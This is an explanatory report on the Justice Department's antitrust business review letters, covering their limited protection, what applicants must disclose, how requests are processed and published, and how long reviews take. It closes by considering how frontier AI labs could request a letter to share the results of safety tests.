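# Justice Department business review letters and cooperation between competitors, from technical standards to AI safety

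## What is a business review letter, and what protection does it give?

A business review letter is a written answer from the Antitrust Division of the US Department of Justice ("the Division") to companies that want to know, before they go ahead with a plan, whether the Division would sue over it. The companies describe the plan in a request letter, and the Division replies with its present enforcement intention, meaning what it intends to do as of the date of the reply. Joint ventures and programs to collect and circulate business information have been among the most frequent subjects, according to the Department's *What Is A Business Review?*. Both often involve competitors.

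Competitors ask for a business review letter because they cannot be sure how antitrust law applies to them. The law professor E. Thomas Sullivan recounts in *The Antitrust Division as a Regulatory Agency* (1986) that Congress wrote only general principles into the main statute, the Sherman Act of 1890, and expected the courts to work out the rest case by case. Lawyers advising two rivals can usually find decisions about somewhat similar arrangements, but often none about the exact one their clients have in mind. If the rivals guess wrong, the government can bring criminal cases for fines and imprisonment or civil cases for a court order, and private parties can sue for treble damages (three times what they lost).

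AI developers now face the same uncertainty. In *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of contributors how the law should treat competing AI firms that agree, for safety reasons, to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. The options were to treat the agreement as ordinary cooperation that helps competition or as something that needs special protection.

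### Section 1 and how courts apply it

Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Taken literally, that would cover almost any contract. For example, a farmer who promises this year's wheat to one mill can no longer sell it to another. Courts have therefore long read the section as banning only unreasonable restraints, and they have two main ways of deciding what is unreasonable.

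Under the per se rule, some agreements, such as price fixing and bid rigging, are illegal without any inquiry into their effects. Suppose three paving companies agree that one of them will win a city's road contract and the other two will put in high bids. Once a prosecutor has proved the agreement, the companies cannot defend themselves by showing that the city paid a fair price. The Division prosecutes such agreements as crimes. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) lists a jury conviction for bid rigging in the third quarter of 2026, along with the first guilty plea in an investigation of the bovine artificial insemination industry.

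Most other agreements fall under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's harms to competition against its benefits to competition. *Better to Ask for Permission or Roll the Enforcement Dice?*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a January 2013 letter in which the Division considered these effects. A fuel services company and an aviation company wanted to form a joint venture that would be the sole provider of flight support services at a Connecticut airport. The Division had "no present intention" to challenge the venture, even though it would have no competitors there, partly because it did not appear to produce anticompetitive effects.

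Companies can't always tell in advance which test a court will use. In *Broadcast Music v. CBS*, a 1979 Supreme Court case, thousands of composers licensed their songs through two organisations, each of which charged a single fee for its whole catalogue. The composers had literally fixed a price, but the Court refused to apply the per se rule because the blanket licence was in effect a new product that no composer could have offered alone. Companies planning another unusual form of cooperation can't be sure a court will treat it the same way.

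Exchanges of information are harder still, since the companies may have agreed on nothing except to share facts. The worry is competitively sensitive information, such as prices, costs, output and product plans. A producer that knows its rivals are about to cut output can cut its own and wait for prices to rise, without any secret meeting. Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) summarises a lawsuit in which the plaintiffs allege that turkey producers exchanged confidential price data through a benchmarking service named Agri Stats and used it to reduce supply.

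The Division is not a party to that case, but in March 2026 it filed a statement of interest, a brief giving the government's view of the law. It took no position on who should win, but it rejected the defendants' suggestion that the plaintiffs must show an exchange of individualised data, as well as a demand for a statistical comparison of prices before and after the exchange. A month earlier, it had filed a similar brief in a case about frozen potato products, arguing that competitors can be acting together if they share information and expect the others to reciprocate, even when a third party runs the exchange. It also disputed the idea that aggregated, backward-looking data cannot do harm.

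These briefs are arguments to a court, and judges may not accept them. But companies that want to exchange information commonly rely on a neutral intermediary, aggregated figures and a time lag, and the Division does not think any of these guarantees that an exchange is legal. Arnold & Porter adds that, in the Division's view, sharing information can violate Section 1 even without proof of an agreement to fix prices.

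### What a letter commits the Division to

The governing rule, the U.S. Department of Justice's *28 CFR § 50.6 Antitrust Division Business Review Procedure*, begins by stating that the Department has no authority to give advisory opinions to private parties. An advisory opinion would be an official view on whether the conduct is lawful, while a business review letter states only what the Division itself plans to do. The Division may have no present intention to sue because the conduct is lawful, because the harm looks small, or because the case would be hard to win.

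A letter also does not exempt the companies from the antitrust laws. Section 1 applies to them after a favourable letter just as it did before. An exemption would take their conduct outside those laws altogether, and creating one generally requires an act of Congress.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Introduction to Antitrust Division Business Reviews* (2013) lists three usual answers to a request. The Division may say that it has no present intention to bring an enforcement action, decline to state its intentions, or say that it will sue if the companies go ahead. If it declines to state its intentions, it may or may not sue. The Division can also refuse to consider a request, and it usually does so when the companies have already started the conduct, because the procedure covers only proposals. Companies can rely only on a written letter signed by the head of the Division or a delegate,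 not on what a staff lawyer tells them by phone.

Even the most favorable of these answers gives limited protection against later action. Under paragraph 9 of the rule, the Division remains "completely free" to bring any action it later believes the public interest requires. In 1962, a federal court in Rhode Island likewise held in *United States v. Grinnell* that a "present intention not to take action" is not future immunity. The Division's *Introduction* also cites the Supreme Court's 1957 decision against du Pont, in a case the government brought some thirty years after the company bought its stake in General Motors. The officials whose intention a letter expresses may also leave. Arnold & Porter note that the Division's head, Gail Slater, stepped down in February 2026 and that Omeed Assefi took over as acting head.

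The assurance is firmer for criminal cases. After stating an intention not to sue, the Division has never brought a criminal case where the applicants made "full and true disclosure" with their request. The rule describes this as past practice and does not guarantee that it will continue. Still, executives fear prison most, so the unbroken record is valuable to them. The assurance depends on full disclosure, so applicants must give the Division all relevant data, including their operative documents and the details of any side understandings.

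Law firms have sometimes described the protection more generously. Writing in 2020 about the Covid-19 letters, White & Case said that a letter offers potential immunity from criminal prosecution and civil government enforcement, as well as strong defences in private suits. Even potential immunity is hard to reconcile with paragraph 9 or with *Grinnell*. The claim about private suits is more plausible if it means that a defendant can show the judge that the Division reviewed the plan and saw no reason to sue. That might well persuade the judge, who would still be free to disagree.

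### Who can rely on a letter, and who can still sue

Only the parties that joined the request can rely on the letter. Suppose five companies request and receive a favourable letter about a scheme for sharing information, and a year later a sixth wants to join on identical terms. Under paragraph 4 of the U.S. Department of Justice rule, the letter does not apply to the sixth company. That company can read the letter to infer how the Antitrust Division thinks, but it would need to make its own request to get a statement of the Division's intentions towards it.

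The letter also does not bind anyone outside the Department, including the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The U.S. Department of Justice's *Template pursuant to Section 3(a) of the Framework on Competition Agency Procedures* (2018) describes the Department and the FTC as jointly responsible for enforcing the federal antitrust laws. The FTC can challenge many of the same agreements under its own statute, and its leaders may see a proposal differently. In September 2026 its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of AI companies that were asking Washington for more safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions so that they could agree on limits to AI development, as Law360 reported in *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

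State attorneys general can also bring antitrust cases, and they do not always stop when the Justice Department does. In March 2026 the Department settled its monopolisation case against the concert company Live Nation during the trial. Three states also settled, but Arnold & Porter reported the following month that more than 30 states and the District of Columbia were still litigating. Another case involved RealPage, whose software landlords use to set rents. According to Morrison Foerster, the Division agreed a proposed settlement with one more landlord while a federal court let a bipartisan group of states pursue their own claims. These examples involve settlements rather than review letters, but a state that keeps suing after the Department has gone to trial and settled seems unlikely to feel bound by a letter the Department wrote before the conduct began.

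Morrison Foerster say explicitly that a letter does not bind private plaintiffs or the courts. Customers who believe that a collaboration raised their prices can still sue for treble damages after the Division publishes a favourable letter.

How much this matters depends on who is likely to sue. Sullivan observed in 1986 that a merger the Department left alone would probably go unchallenged, in part because private merger cases are difficult to bring. The inference is weaker for collaborations that involve sharing information. The disputes over turkey and frozen potatoes, for example, reached the courts without the Division as a plaintiff.

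### From the "railroad release" to the 1968 rule

The idea of asking the government before acting is almost as old as the Sherman Act. Sullivan traces it to Theodore Roosevelt's administration, which twice gave advisory opinions. The modern letter developed directly from the "railroad release", under which the Division reviewed proposed conduct and agreed not to bring criminal proceedings. The release covered only criminal proceedings, so the unbroken record described in paragraph 9 continues the oldest part of the practice.

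The Division later extended the practice to mergers. Under this "merger clearance" procedure, it stated its present enforcement intention about a planned merger or acquisition, wording that the current rule retains. The Department then set out the practice in regulations, the Business Review Procedure, which it issued on February 1, 1968, and amended in December 1973 and March 1977. In 1976 Congress passed the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, which requires companies to notify the government of large mergers in advance. Under the current rule, requesting a letter does not relieve anyone of that duty. This provision presumably dates from the 1977 amendment.

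Sullivan was wary of the procedure. He thought the Division had turned from an agency that litigates into one that regulates, contrary to the original intention of the Sherman Act, and he described the letters as a power to "approve or disapprove" conduct. That overstates the Division's legal power, because it cannot forbid anything by letter and has to persuade a court. In practice he had a point, since few companies would go ahead after the Division had told them in writing that it would sue. He also warned that such a review process could serve a deregulating administration or one with an industrial policy equally well, which applicants have reason to keep in mind when they ask how long a favourable answer will last.

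### Use since 1991 and the reopening in July 2026

The Division issued more than 150 letters between 1991 and 2021, by Morrison Foerster's count. It received fewer than five requests a year from 2009 to 2019, and issued nine letters in 2020. These figures mix letters with requests, so subtraction gives only a rough estimate for 1991 to 2008. That estimate is about a hundred letters, or between five and six a year, which means the programme was small even in its busier period.

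The pandemic caused the jump in letters in 2020. Companies wanted to cooperate on shortages and other disruptions, and the Division and the FTC set up an expedited procedure for them. Bloomberg Law's *Flurry of DOJ Business Review Letters Breaks Trend* (2020) found that by late May the Division had issued more letters since the start of the crisis than in all the earlier years of the Trump administration. The programme became inactive when the Biden administration took office in 2021 and stayed that way for more than five years.

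On July 8, 2026, Dina Kallay, the Deputy Assistant Attorney General for international, policy and appellate matters, reopened the business review process with an "open invitation" to companies to ask the Division about conduct they were considering. She was speaking at *America's Competitive Edge* (2026), a Hudson Institute event on antitrust, technology standards and intellectual property. According to Morrison Foerster, she said the process would give companies greater certainty about the Division's views and comfort that it would not challenge them later. The text of the rule offers less comfort about later challenges. Four weeks after the speech, the Division withdrew a letter it had issued in 1987. In *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*, the Skadden partners Lent and Schwartz (2026) treat the timing as a lesson in the limits of such guidance.

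Companies will probably request more letters than in the 2010s because they have lost the general guidance they used to consult. In April 2000 the Division and the FTC published the *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, which explained how the agencies weighed the benefits and harms of joint research, joint production and similar arrangements. The guidelines also contained a safety zone. According to Mondaq's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations*, the agencies would not challenge a collaboration if it and its participants together held no more than 20 percent of each market it might affect.

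The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, saying that the text had fallen behind the case law and did not deal with newer technologies such as artificial intelligence and algorithmic pricing. Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, dissented. The agencies had earlier withdrawn a set of healthcare policy statements that included safe harbours for some exchanges of information (DLA Piper, *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines*, 2026). So by 2025 no current document set out the agencies' general approach to collaboration, and because the letter programme was dormant, a company could not get a specific answer either.

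On February 23, 2026, the two agencies opened a public inquiry into replacement guidance, with comments due by April 24. They asked which kinds of collaboration need guidance, such as joint licensing and conditional dealing with competitors, and which new technologies and business models do, such as algorithmic pricing and data sharing. On July 1, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described the agencies as still revising the guidelines. The agencies do not appear to have issued a replacement by mid-November.

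New guidelines would reduce the need for letters but not eliminate it. A company can read guidelines for free and in private, whereas requesting a letter means opening its files to the Division. But guidelines cannot settle a close case, and they may be least useful to the companies with the most to lose. The 20 percent zone in the old guidelines never helped leading firms in a concentrated industry that wanted to act together. Even while those guidelines were in force, a business review letter was the closest such firms could get to an answer in advance.

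## What must applicants disclose, and what is made public?

The main burden of requesting a business review letter is disclosing information. Morrison Foerster describe this as the drawback of the reopened programme, and warn that companies may disclose the information without getting a clear answer. The terms are in 28 CFR 50.6, a rule of eleven short paragraphs. The 2010 official printing of the Department of Justice's *Antitrust Division business review procedure* dates the wording to March 1977, and Morrison Foerster quoted the same duty of disclosure in July 2026.

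Suppose five elevator manufacturers want to pool their records of brake failures, so that each can learn about a dangerous part before it fails in its own elevators. The five compete for the same contracts, and the records would reveal which suppliers each uses and how many elevators it has in service. Their lawyers suggest asking the Division before they share anything.

### Making the request

Under paragraph 1, the manufacturers write to the Assistant Attorney General who heads the Division. Paragraph 2 limits the procedure to proposed conduct, so they have to write before they exchange any records. They can negotiate and draft their agreement before then, and they need a draft to send. Paragraph 3 lets the Division refuse to consider a request and sets no criteria for refusing.

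The Division also declines most requests for letters about mergers. Its staff handbook, the *Antitrust Division Manual* (4th ed., 2008), explains that the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act removed much of the need for such letters. The Division makes an exception only for a very limited number of health care mergers. It has revised the manual since 2008, so some details of staff practice may have changed.

If another agency has to approve the plan, paragraph 7 normally requires the applicants to wait for that approval. The Division will consider the request first only if waiting would impose "exceptional and unnecessary burdens" or if the agency wants the companies to request a letter. The applicants are not then allowed to tell the agency that the Division sees no harm to competition. The letter is about lawsuits, so it does not address harms that would never justify one but that a regulator may have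 to consider.

### What the companies hand over

Paragraph 5 requires applicants to make full disclosure, including background information, complete copies of the operative documents and a detailed statement of any related oral understanding. Suppose the manufacturers' draft contract covers only brake records, but their engineers have also agreed to tell one another which suppliers they mean to drop. The companies must write down that second agreement and submit it. The Division may well be more interested in it than in the contract, because competitors who drop a supplier together may be running a boycott.

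The duty to disclose continues after the companies file. They must supply whatever else the Division requests and promptly confirm in writing any answers they give by phone. Every company that joins the request has the same duty. The rule doesn't specify what happens to companies that disclosed everything if another applicant held something back, so a company has reason to choose its co-applicants carefully.

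"All relevant data" is a vague standard, but the U.S. Department of Justice's *What Is A Business Review?* gives a much fuller list of what to submit for joint ventures and exchanges of information. The list comes from a 1992 pilot scheme, under which companies that sent everything at the start could hope for a quicker answer. Using it is optional, but many applicants have treated it as a model since then, according to the manual, and staff recommend it to companies that ask for advice before filing.

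For an exchange of information, the manufacturers would describe how detailed and how recent the data is, enclose a sample, and explain how they will share it. They would also describe any safeguards that keep one company's figures from its rivals. Staff also want to know how similar the products are, how companies usually set prices, and how much anyone can already find out about individual sales and competitors. Similarity matters because rivals with nearly identical products can coordinate on a single price, with much less to agree on than if they designed each elevator to order.

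The manufacturers would also identify the competitors staying out of the exchange and show how important they are, for example by market share. They would name the ten largest customers in the area and estimate how much each buys in a year. These customers would lose the most if prices rose, so staff can also use the list to decide whom to call.

If the five instead planned a joint company to make brakes, they would also have to say whether the owners could still compete with it, what information would flow back to them from it, and which other companies could enter the market within one or two years. They would have to send any document about their own business plans for brakes that they had prepared in the two years before forming the venture. This is probably the most intrusive item on the list, since it covers what each company intended to do on its own. It is also very useful to the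 staff, who need to work out how much competition the venture would replace.

For both kinds of plan, the list includes documents about whether the arrangement is legal and how it would affect competition or prices. It clearly covers an email in which a sales manager hopes that the exchange will "calm the market down." Read literally, it also covers advice from the companies' own lawyers, since it has no exception for legally privileged documents. Companies would presumably claim privilege, as they do in other investigations. Applicants who use the list must state in writing that they have searched in good faith and provided everything it covers.

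### How the request moves through the Division

The Division's Office of Operations logs the request and sends it to the section or field office that handles the product. Staff then treat it much like any other investigation. They must get authority for a preliminary investigation, and until then they may contact only the applicants and other federal agencies.

Staff also need clearance from the FTC before they can begin the review, so that the two agencies do not investigate the same thing twice. They may collect public information while they wait. The agencies have used some version of this clearance system since 1938. Another chapter of the Department of Justice manual applies it to business reviews and to the advisory opinions that the FTC gives under its own procedure.

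The FTC can object and claim the matter. Liaison officers from the two agencies try to settle the dispute, and if they and their superiors fail, the dispute goes to the head of the Division and the FTC chairman. Non-merger matters generally go to the agency that first identified the problem, unless the other has overwhelming expertise in the product. It is not obvious how this rule applies when the companies identified the problem themselves. On rare occasions, an agency may also refuse clearance without wanting the matter, for example because a review could interfere with its own open investigation.

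Once the FTC has agreed, staff can look beyond the applicants' papers. Paragraph 5 allows the Division to make whatever independent inquiries it thinks appropriate, and the manual encourages staff to involve an economist. In *Green v. Kleindienst* (1974), a case about public access to the Division's files, Judge Oliver Gasch described a full investigation that might include interviews with competitors and others the plan could affect. So the manufacturers' rivals and customers may hear about the plan from Division staff well before the Division publishes anything.

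At the end, staff write a memorandum with their recommendation and draft the letter and a press release. The section chief reviews the drafts and sends them to the Office of Operations. The head or acting head of the Division signs the letter.

### What the answer can be

Paragraph 8 lets the Division state its present enforcement intention, decline to pass judgment on the request, or take another position it considers appropriate. The Department's documents differ on how it words an unfavourable answer. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Introduction* and an older, fuller version of it give the answer as a statement that the Department will sue. The 2008 manual gives it as a statement that the Department "cannot state that it would not challenge" the plan.

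The Department of Justice manual gives reasons for the softer wording. A lawsuit could consume considerable resources, and the Division can't be sure it would bring one until it has investigated fully. It therefore rarely writes that it is likely to sue. People in the field understand the double negative as a no, but someone reading old letters for precedents could mistake a refusal for uncertainty. The manual is probably the better guide to what a letter will contain, because the Division wrote it for the staff who draft the letters.

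The letter also describes what the applicants told the Division they would do. If the manufacturers promised to remove customers' names from the brake records and later stopped, anyone could compare their conduct with the published letter. Under paragraph 6, applicants may rely only on that signed letter.

Companies that dislike the answer can do little about it. Holly Farms, a poultry company, asked about joining the National Broiler Marketing Association, and the Division declined to say that it did not intend to sue. The company challenged the refusal under the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute that lets people contest federal agencies' decisions in court. In 1973 a federal court in North Carolina dismissed the case because the Attorney General has discretion over whether to bring an antitrust suit.

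As of the 2008 manual, no other applicant had gone to court over an answer. The judge suggested that the result might be different for a company that had relied on an earlier ruling and was already doing something that exposed it to prosecution. That could help a company whose favourable letter the Division later withdraws, but the remark was not part of the decision and does not bind other courts.

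The Division's record of never bringing criminal cases covers only companies that made full disclosure "at the time of presenting the request" (paragraph 9). Read literally, that wording excludes a company that omits a side agreement and produces it two months later, when staff ask. The record also excludes companies that withdrew their requests and those whose requests the Division declined to answer.

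The record is also less impressive than it sounds, because few recipients of a favourable letter were ever likely to be prosecuted. Companies that fix prices don't usually request a letter, and the Division would not give them a favourable one if they did.

### What the public sees

Under paragraph 10(a), the Division places the request and the letter in a public file when it notifies the applicants. It normally also issues a press release and posts the request and letter online. In 2020, the Department of Justice's *Business Reviews* page linked to letters and request letters from 1991 onwards, and to indexes going back to 1968.

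The public would therefore see an unfavourable answer at the same time as the manufacturers, so they could not quietly drop the plan after receiving one. The same applies if the Division declines to pass judgment on the request, because that is one of the outcomes in paragraph 8. A refusal to consider the request at all, under paragraph 3, seems to be different because paragraph 10(a) covers only actions under paragraph 8.

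The supporting information goes into the file within thirty days and stays there for a year, after which the Division returns or disposes of the documents. A company that finds a 2002 letter about a plan like its own can read what the applicants claimed, but it probably can't check the market data and contracts behind those claims.

Applicants can ask the Division to delay publication, as long as they ask before the information becomes public. Paragraph 10(c) requires them to show three things:

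1. exactly which documents, or parts of documents, they want to keep out of the file;
2. the minimum period for which they need this;
3. good cause for both, including the harm that disclosure would do to their operations or to their relationships with customers, employees, suppliers, stockholders or competitors.

The manufacturers might mark the pages that name their ten largest customers, ask the Division to keep those pages secret for three years, and explain that a rival could use the names to win those customers away. They could not simply ask the Division to keep everything secret indefinitely. The Department makes the final decision on what to withhold and for how long.

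The rule provides only for delay, but the Division's *Introduction* says the Division may withhold information. It usually withholds confidential commercial or financial information, which the Freedom of Information Act exempts from compulsory disclosure. Paragraph 10(e) may explain the difference, because it makes publication subject to statutory restrictions, executive orders and the national interest. The rule does not define the national interest or explain how an applicant would invoke it. If the manufacturers' records showed how to disable the brakes in a government building, the manufacturers could at least argue that the national interest justified withholding them.

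Applicants may not be able to keep the request itself secret once the Division has acted on it. Paragraph 10(d) lets the Division issue a press release that names them and describes its action in general terms, even if it agrees to withhold their documents.

### Withdrawal and what the Division keeps

Paragraph 11 lets the manufacturers withdraw their request at any time. The Division publishes a request only after answering it, so withdrawing before the answer should keep the request out of the public file. Lawyers who expect an unfavourable answer have a reason to withdraw, so the published letters probably make the Division look more favourable to applicants than it is.

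If companies withdraw, the Division may still keep their documents and use them "for all governmental purposes". It can also send the companies comments on the withdrawn plan, and it can act later even if it takes no action at the time.

The Division has used applicants' information to prepare other cases. Thomas Kauper, then its head, gave two examples in a 1973 affidavit in *Green v. Kleindienst*. The Division had reviewed General Electric's sale of its computer operations to Honeywell, and it was using what it had learned to prepare its case against IBM. It was also drawing on its reviews of farm cooperatives to prepare a case against the National Broiler Marketing Association, which Holly Farms had wanted to join. Kauper explained that the Division could use information this way even if it had told the applicants that it had no present intention to sue.

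Gasch noted that the Division could also use the material against the applicants. The FTC can ask for access to the Division's files, within the limits of the law and the agencies' policies. In the elevator case, the Division might find signs in the failure records that two brake suppliers had divided the market between them. It could then investigate the suppliers, who had never asked for a letter and might not know that one existed.

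### How publicity affects candour

The plaintiffs in *Green v. Kleindienst* belonged to a public interest organisation, the Corporate Accountability Research Group, and had requested the review files under the Freedom of Information Act. The Department released 83 of the 85 letters from 1968 to 1972 but withheld the companies' requests and the supporting factual material. Gasch ruled that the Department could withhold them because the Act exempted investigatory files compiled for law enforcement. He also thought that businesses would be more forthcoming if they knew the public would not see their submissions.

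The Justice Department's rule now makes public much of what Gasch allowed the Department to withhold. Paragraph 10(e) calls this a "policy determination", which presents disclosure as the Department's own choice. One good reason for disclosure is that other companies can learn how the Division reasons. Another is that customers who might pay higher prices can object, and the Division can still change its mind. Disclosure also makes it harder for officials to do favours for a well-connected industry.

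But Gasch's concern was reasonable. Lawyers who know that rivals and potential plaintiffs will read a request may leave out an awkward fact that the Division would have wanted to know. Paragraph 10(c) is meant to prevent this by letting companies tell the Division things that the public won't see for some time. But the companies may have to hand over the documents before they know whether the Department will agree to delay publication, and if it refuses, the rule gives them no right to take the documents back.

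Congress protected applicants' information more firmly in the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993. Companies in a research or production joint venture can notify the Division and the FTC of their plans. If they are later sued over conduct covered by the notification, they are liable for actual rather than treble damages. The government publishes a notice that names the parties and describes their planned activity in general terms. The rest of the notification is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, and the government can disclose it only in a legal proceeding, under a protective order.

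The companies get less guidance in return. Staff read the notification to see whether it raises concerns worth investigating, but the statute does not require the Division to say whether it intends to sue. If the elevator manufacturers want that answer, they need to request a business review letter and accept the publicity that comes with it.

For most applicants, though, the public file is probably a smaller worry than paragraph 11. They usually most want to hide commercial or financial information from rivals, and the Division tends to withhold that anyway. But under paragraph 11, a company that candidly describes its plan and market is giving evidence to a prosecutor that may keep it and use it in a later case, even if the company requests confidentiality.

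## How long does a review take?

28 CFR 50.6 sets no deadline for the Division to answer a request. Companies that tire of waiting can only withdraw the request or go ahead without a letter. According to Morrison Foerster, reviews usually took three to six months when the programme was active, but may well take longer now because the Division is short of staff.

Companies that start their collaboration early risk losing the review, so a six-month wait can mean six months in which they do nothing together.

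### Four reviews, from request to answer

Anyone can check the usual range against the published requests and answers, though it takes some searching. The Department of Justice's *Digest of Business Reviews, 2008-2015* lists letters by the date of the answer, and some answers omit the date of the request. For example, the Department of Justice (2000) did not give that date when it wrote to the Electric Power Research Institute about a plan to share information on cyber threats.

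Four requests about technology standards and patents have known dates for both the letter and the answer. Skitol (2006) wrote *Business Review Letter Request* on behalf of VITA, a trade association for embedded computing that wanted a new patent policy. The Department of Justice (2006) answered that autumn. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a much larger standards developer, asked about a similar policy in Dorsey & Whitney's *IEEE-SA Request for Business Review Letter* (2006). The date of the answer to IEEE comes from the published abstract of *Antitrust Enforcement and Standard Setting*, a speech by Masoudi (2007), a Division official.

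The other two requests reached the Division in 2019. Cornell (2019) wrote *The GSM Association Request for Business Review Letter* for GSMA, a mobile phone industry body that was changing how it develops standards. Delrahim (2019), the Division's head, replied in *GSMA Business Review Letter Request*. Hamer (2019), in *Letter of Request for Business Review of Avanci's Proposed 5G Patent Platform*, described a plan by Avanci, a licensing company, to offer vehicle makers a joint licence to 5G patents, and Delrahim (2020) replied.

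| Applicant | Request letter | Answer | Days elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSMA | July 25, 2019 | November 27, 2019 | 125 |
| VITA | June 15, 2006 | October 30, 2006 | 137 |
| IEEE | November 29, 2006 | April 30, 2007 | 152 |
| Avanci | November 21, 2019 | July 28, 2020 | 250 |

The median is about 145 days, or a little under five months. Three of the four reviews fall within Morrison Foerster's range, but none comes close to three months. Avanci waited more than eight months, and IPWatchdog's *DOJ Affirms Pro-Competitive Benefits of End-Device Licensing in Avanci 5G Platform Review* (2020) called it an "eight-month review." The pandemic began during that review, and the rush of Covid-19 requests may have taken up staff time.

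These four reviews are a small, non-random sample. All of them concern standards or patents, and all the applicants got a favourable answer. The Division might be quicker or slower with other subjects, or when it intends to refuse. Still, based on this record, a company could reasonably expect an answer in five months and plan for a wait of eight.

A recent letter on the same subject does not seem to speed things up much. IEEE filed its request only thirty days after the VITA answer and leaned on it heavily. Dorsey & Whitney identified three differences between the two policies and argued that none of them mattered:

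- IEEE had nearly 1,300 active standards, while VITA had finished 32.
- IEEE had its own rules on disclosing patents.
- IEEE would let patent holders choose whether to announce their licence terms, whereas VITA would require it.

The Division still took 152 days, fifteen more than it took for VITA. That's only one comparison, and IEEE's size may have justified some extra work. But an older letter that resembles an applicant's plan doesn't guarantee a quick answer.

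### What the dates leave out

The review period starts with the request letter, but applicants may have been working on their proposal long before they send it. IEEE began considering changes to its policy in April 2005. Its patent committee held six quarterly public meetings, and dozens of companies and individuals sent hundreds of comments. The Division answered two years after IEEE began, and its review took about a fifth of that time. IEEE would presumably have done most of the earlier work anyway, since it needed its own members to accept the policy.

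According to the trade magazine VITA Technologies, VITA asked the Department how to develop better procedures for disclosing patents before drafting them in the first half of 2006. It submitted the draft in June, held "numerous meetings" to clarify points, and made slight changes before the Division cleared the policy in October. VITA's members still had to approve it, which they expected to do in January.

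GSMA had the shortest wait of the four, but the Division was already familiar with its business. Paul, Weiss (2019), a law firm, explained that GSMA developed the new process after the Division had raised "significant concerns" about the old one. That history probably saved time, because staff already knew how the industry wrote its standards and GSMA knew which objections it had to meet. Companies that bring the Division an unfamiliar plan in an unfamiliar industry would have neither advantage.

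Some dates vary slightly by source, but the differences hardly matter in reviews that last four to eight months. VITA Technologies gives June 8 as the day VITA submitted its policy, a week before the date on the request letter. Venable's *DOJ Letter on Cybersecurity Offers Guidance for Association-Sponsored Information Exchanges* (2014) dates the Division's letter to the cybersecurity company CyberPoint to October 2, 2014, while the Department of Justice (2014) announced it on October 3.

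A bigger problem is that the public file leaves out requests that companies withdrew and requests that the Division never answered. The slowest cases are therefore the most likely to be missing, which makes the process look faster than it is, though outsiders cannot tell by how much.

IEEE delayed its new policy while it waited for the Division's review. In its request letter, IEEE said the policy would take effect on January 1, 2007, 33 days after the date of the letter, unless its board decided otherwise. It had also assured participants that it would not move forward without seeking the Division's view. It held the policy back until the answer came, four months after the planned date. Leopold (2007) reported in *IEEE patent policy passes trust bar at Justice* that the changes would then take effect immediately.

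### The Division's targets for itself

The Department has long known that slow answers discourage companies from requesting reviews. In December 1992, it announced a faster procedure for joint ventures and information exchanges (*Pilot Program Announced to Expedite Business Review Process*, 1992). It blamed the delays mainly on incomplete requests, because staff commonly had to ask for more information before they could consider the merits.

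A request can leave staff with a lot to ask about. Skitol's later request for VITA, for example, was six pages long, with the old and new policies and two lists of members attached, and it ended with an offer to supply whatever else the Division wanted.

The Department promises its "best efforts" to answer within 60 to 90 days if companies send all the listed documents and information at the start. It calls these periods "targets, not deadlines", and it can ask for more information or change the procedure at any time. The Department's website still described the scheme as a pilot in June 2023, more than thirty years after it began.

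The Department of Justice's staff manual sets a more general target of answering any request within 90 days of receiving "all necessary information" from the applicants, absent unusual circumstances. Since the Antitrust Division decides what is necessary, it can meet this target even when applicants wait much longer than 90 days.

At the end of April 2020, more than five months after Hamer's letter, the Division was still missing information for its Avanci review, unless it missed its target or thought the circumstances unusual. For the GSMA review to meet the target, the last piece of information would have had to arrive only about five weeks after the request.

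Some subjects have had their own deadlines. The manual gives staff 30 business days, or about six weeks, to answer requests about export trade, again counting from when they have all the relevant data. In 1993, the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission committed to answering health care requests faster, according to their *Statements of Antitrust Enforcement Policy in Health Care*. The manual put the deadlines at 90 days for many of these requests and 120 days for requests about networks that combine several kinds of provider. Those deadlines presumably lapsed when the agencies withdrew the statements.

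The Division has also moved faster in emergencies. In March 2020 the Department of Justice website listed expedited procedures for hurricanes and Covid-19, and a later Department speech mentioned several expedited letters about information exchange.

Whether the Division can meet any of these targets in 2026 depends partly on how many lawyers it can spare, since the staff who handle reviews also run investigations and lawsuits. Applicants also have to wait for FTC clearance.

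Morrison Foerster's warning about staffing is a forecast, written just after the reopening. The firm said the real test would be the timing and quality of the Division's first response. The Division has a reason to issue its early letters quickly, because a slow start would discourage the companies it has just invited to apply. But the firm also warned that the Division could "sit on a request for half a year."

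### Slow answers and fast-changing models

A standards body can accept a five-month wait if it expects to keep the same policy for years. Hollman, an antitrust lawyer at Baker Botts, cites the Division's two letters to IEEE about its patent policy, from April 2007 and February 2015. IEEE was able to use the first letter for almost eight years. It requested the second when it wanted to change the policy again, including by limiting when patent holders could seek injunctions.

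Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, change their products far more often than that. Suppose several labs want to share the results of safety tests, and each releases a new model at the start of every quarter. They send a request on January 1 describing the models they have just released. If the review takes the median time, they get their answer in late May, when each lab has a newer model. If it takes as long as Avanci's, the answer arrives in September, when the models in the request are two generations old. In the meantime, the labs will probably also have changed their safeguards, such as the filters that block dangerous requests.

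How much this matters depends on how the labs write the request, because the Division's answer covers only the conduct they describe. If they ask to share the results of one test on five named models, the letter won't cover a new model. They could instead describe a standing rule, such as sharing the results of tests for dangerous capabilities on any model, but never prices, release dates or product plans. The letter would then cover new models too, as long as the labs kept to the rule.

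Earlier applicants wrote their requests in this way. The Electric Power Research Institute described the kinds of security information its members would exchange and the subjects they would not discuss, so members could replace their equipment without asking the Division again. It also described real-time reports of attacks, which it thought it might add later. IEEE's policy applied to standards in many fields.

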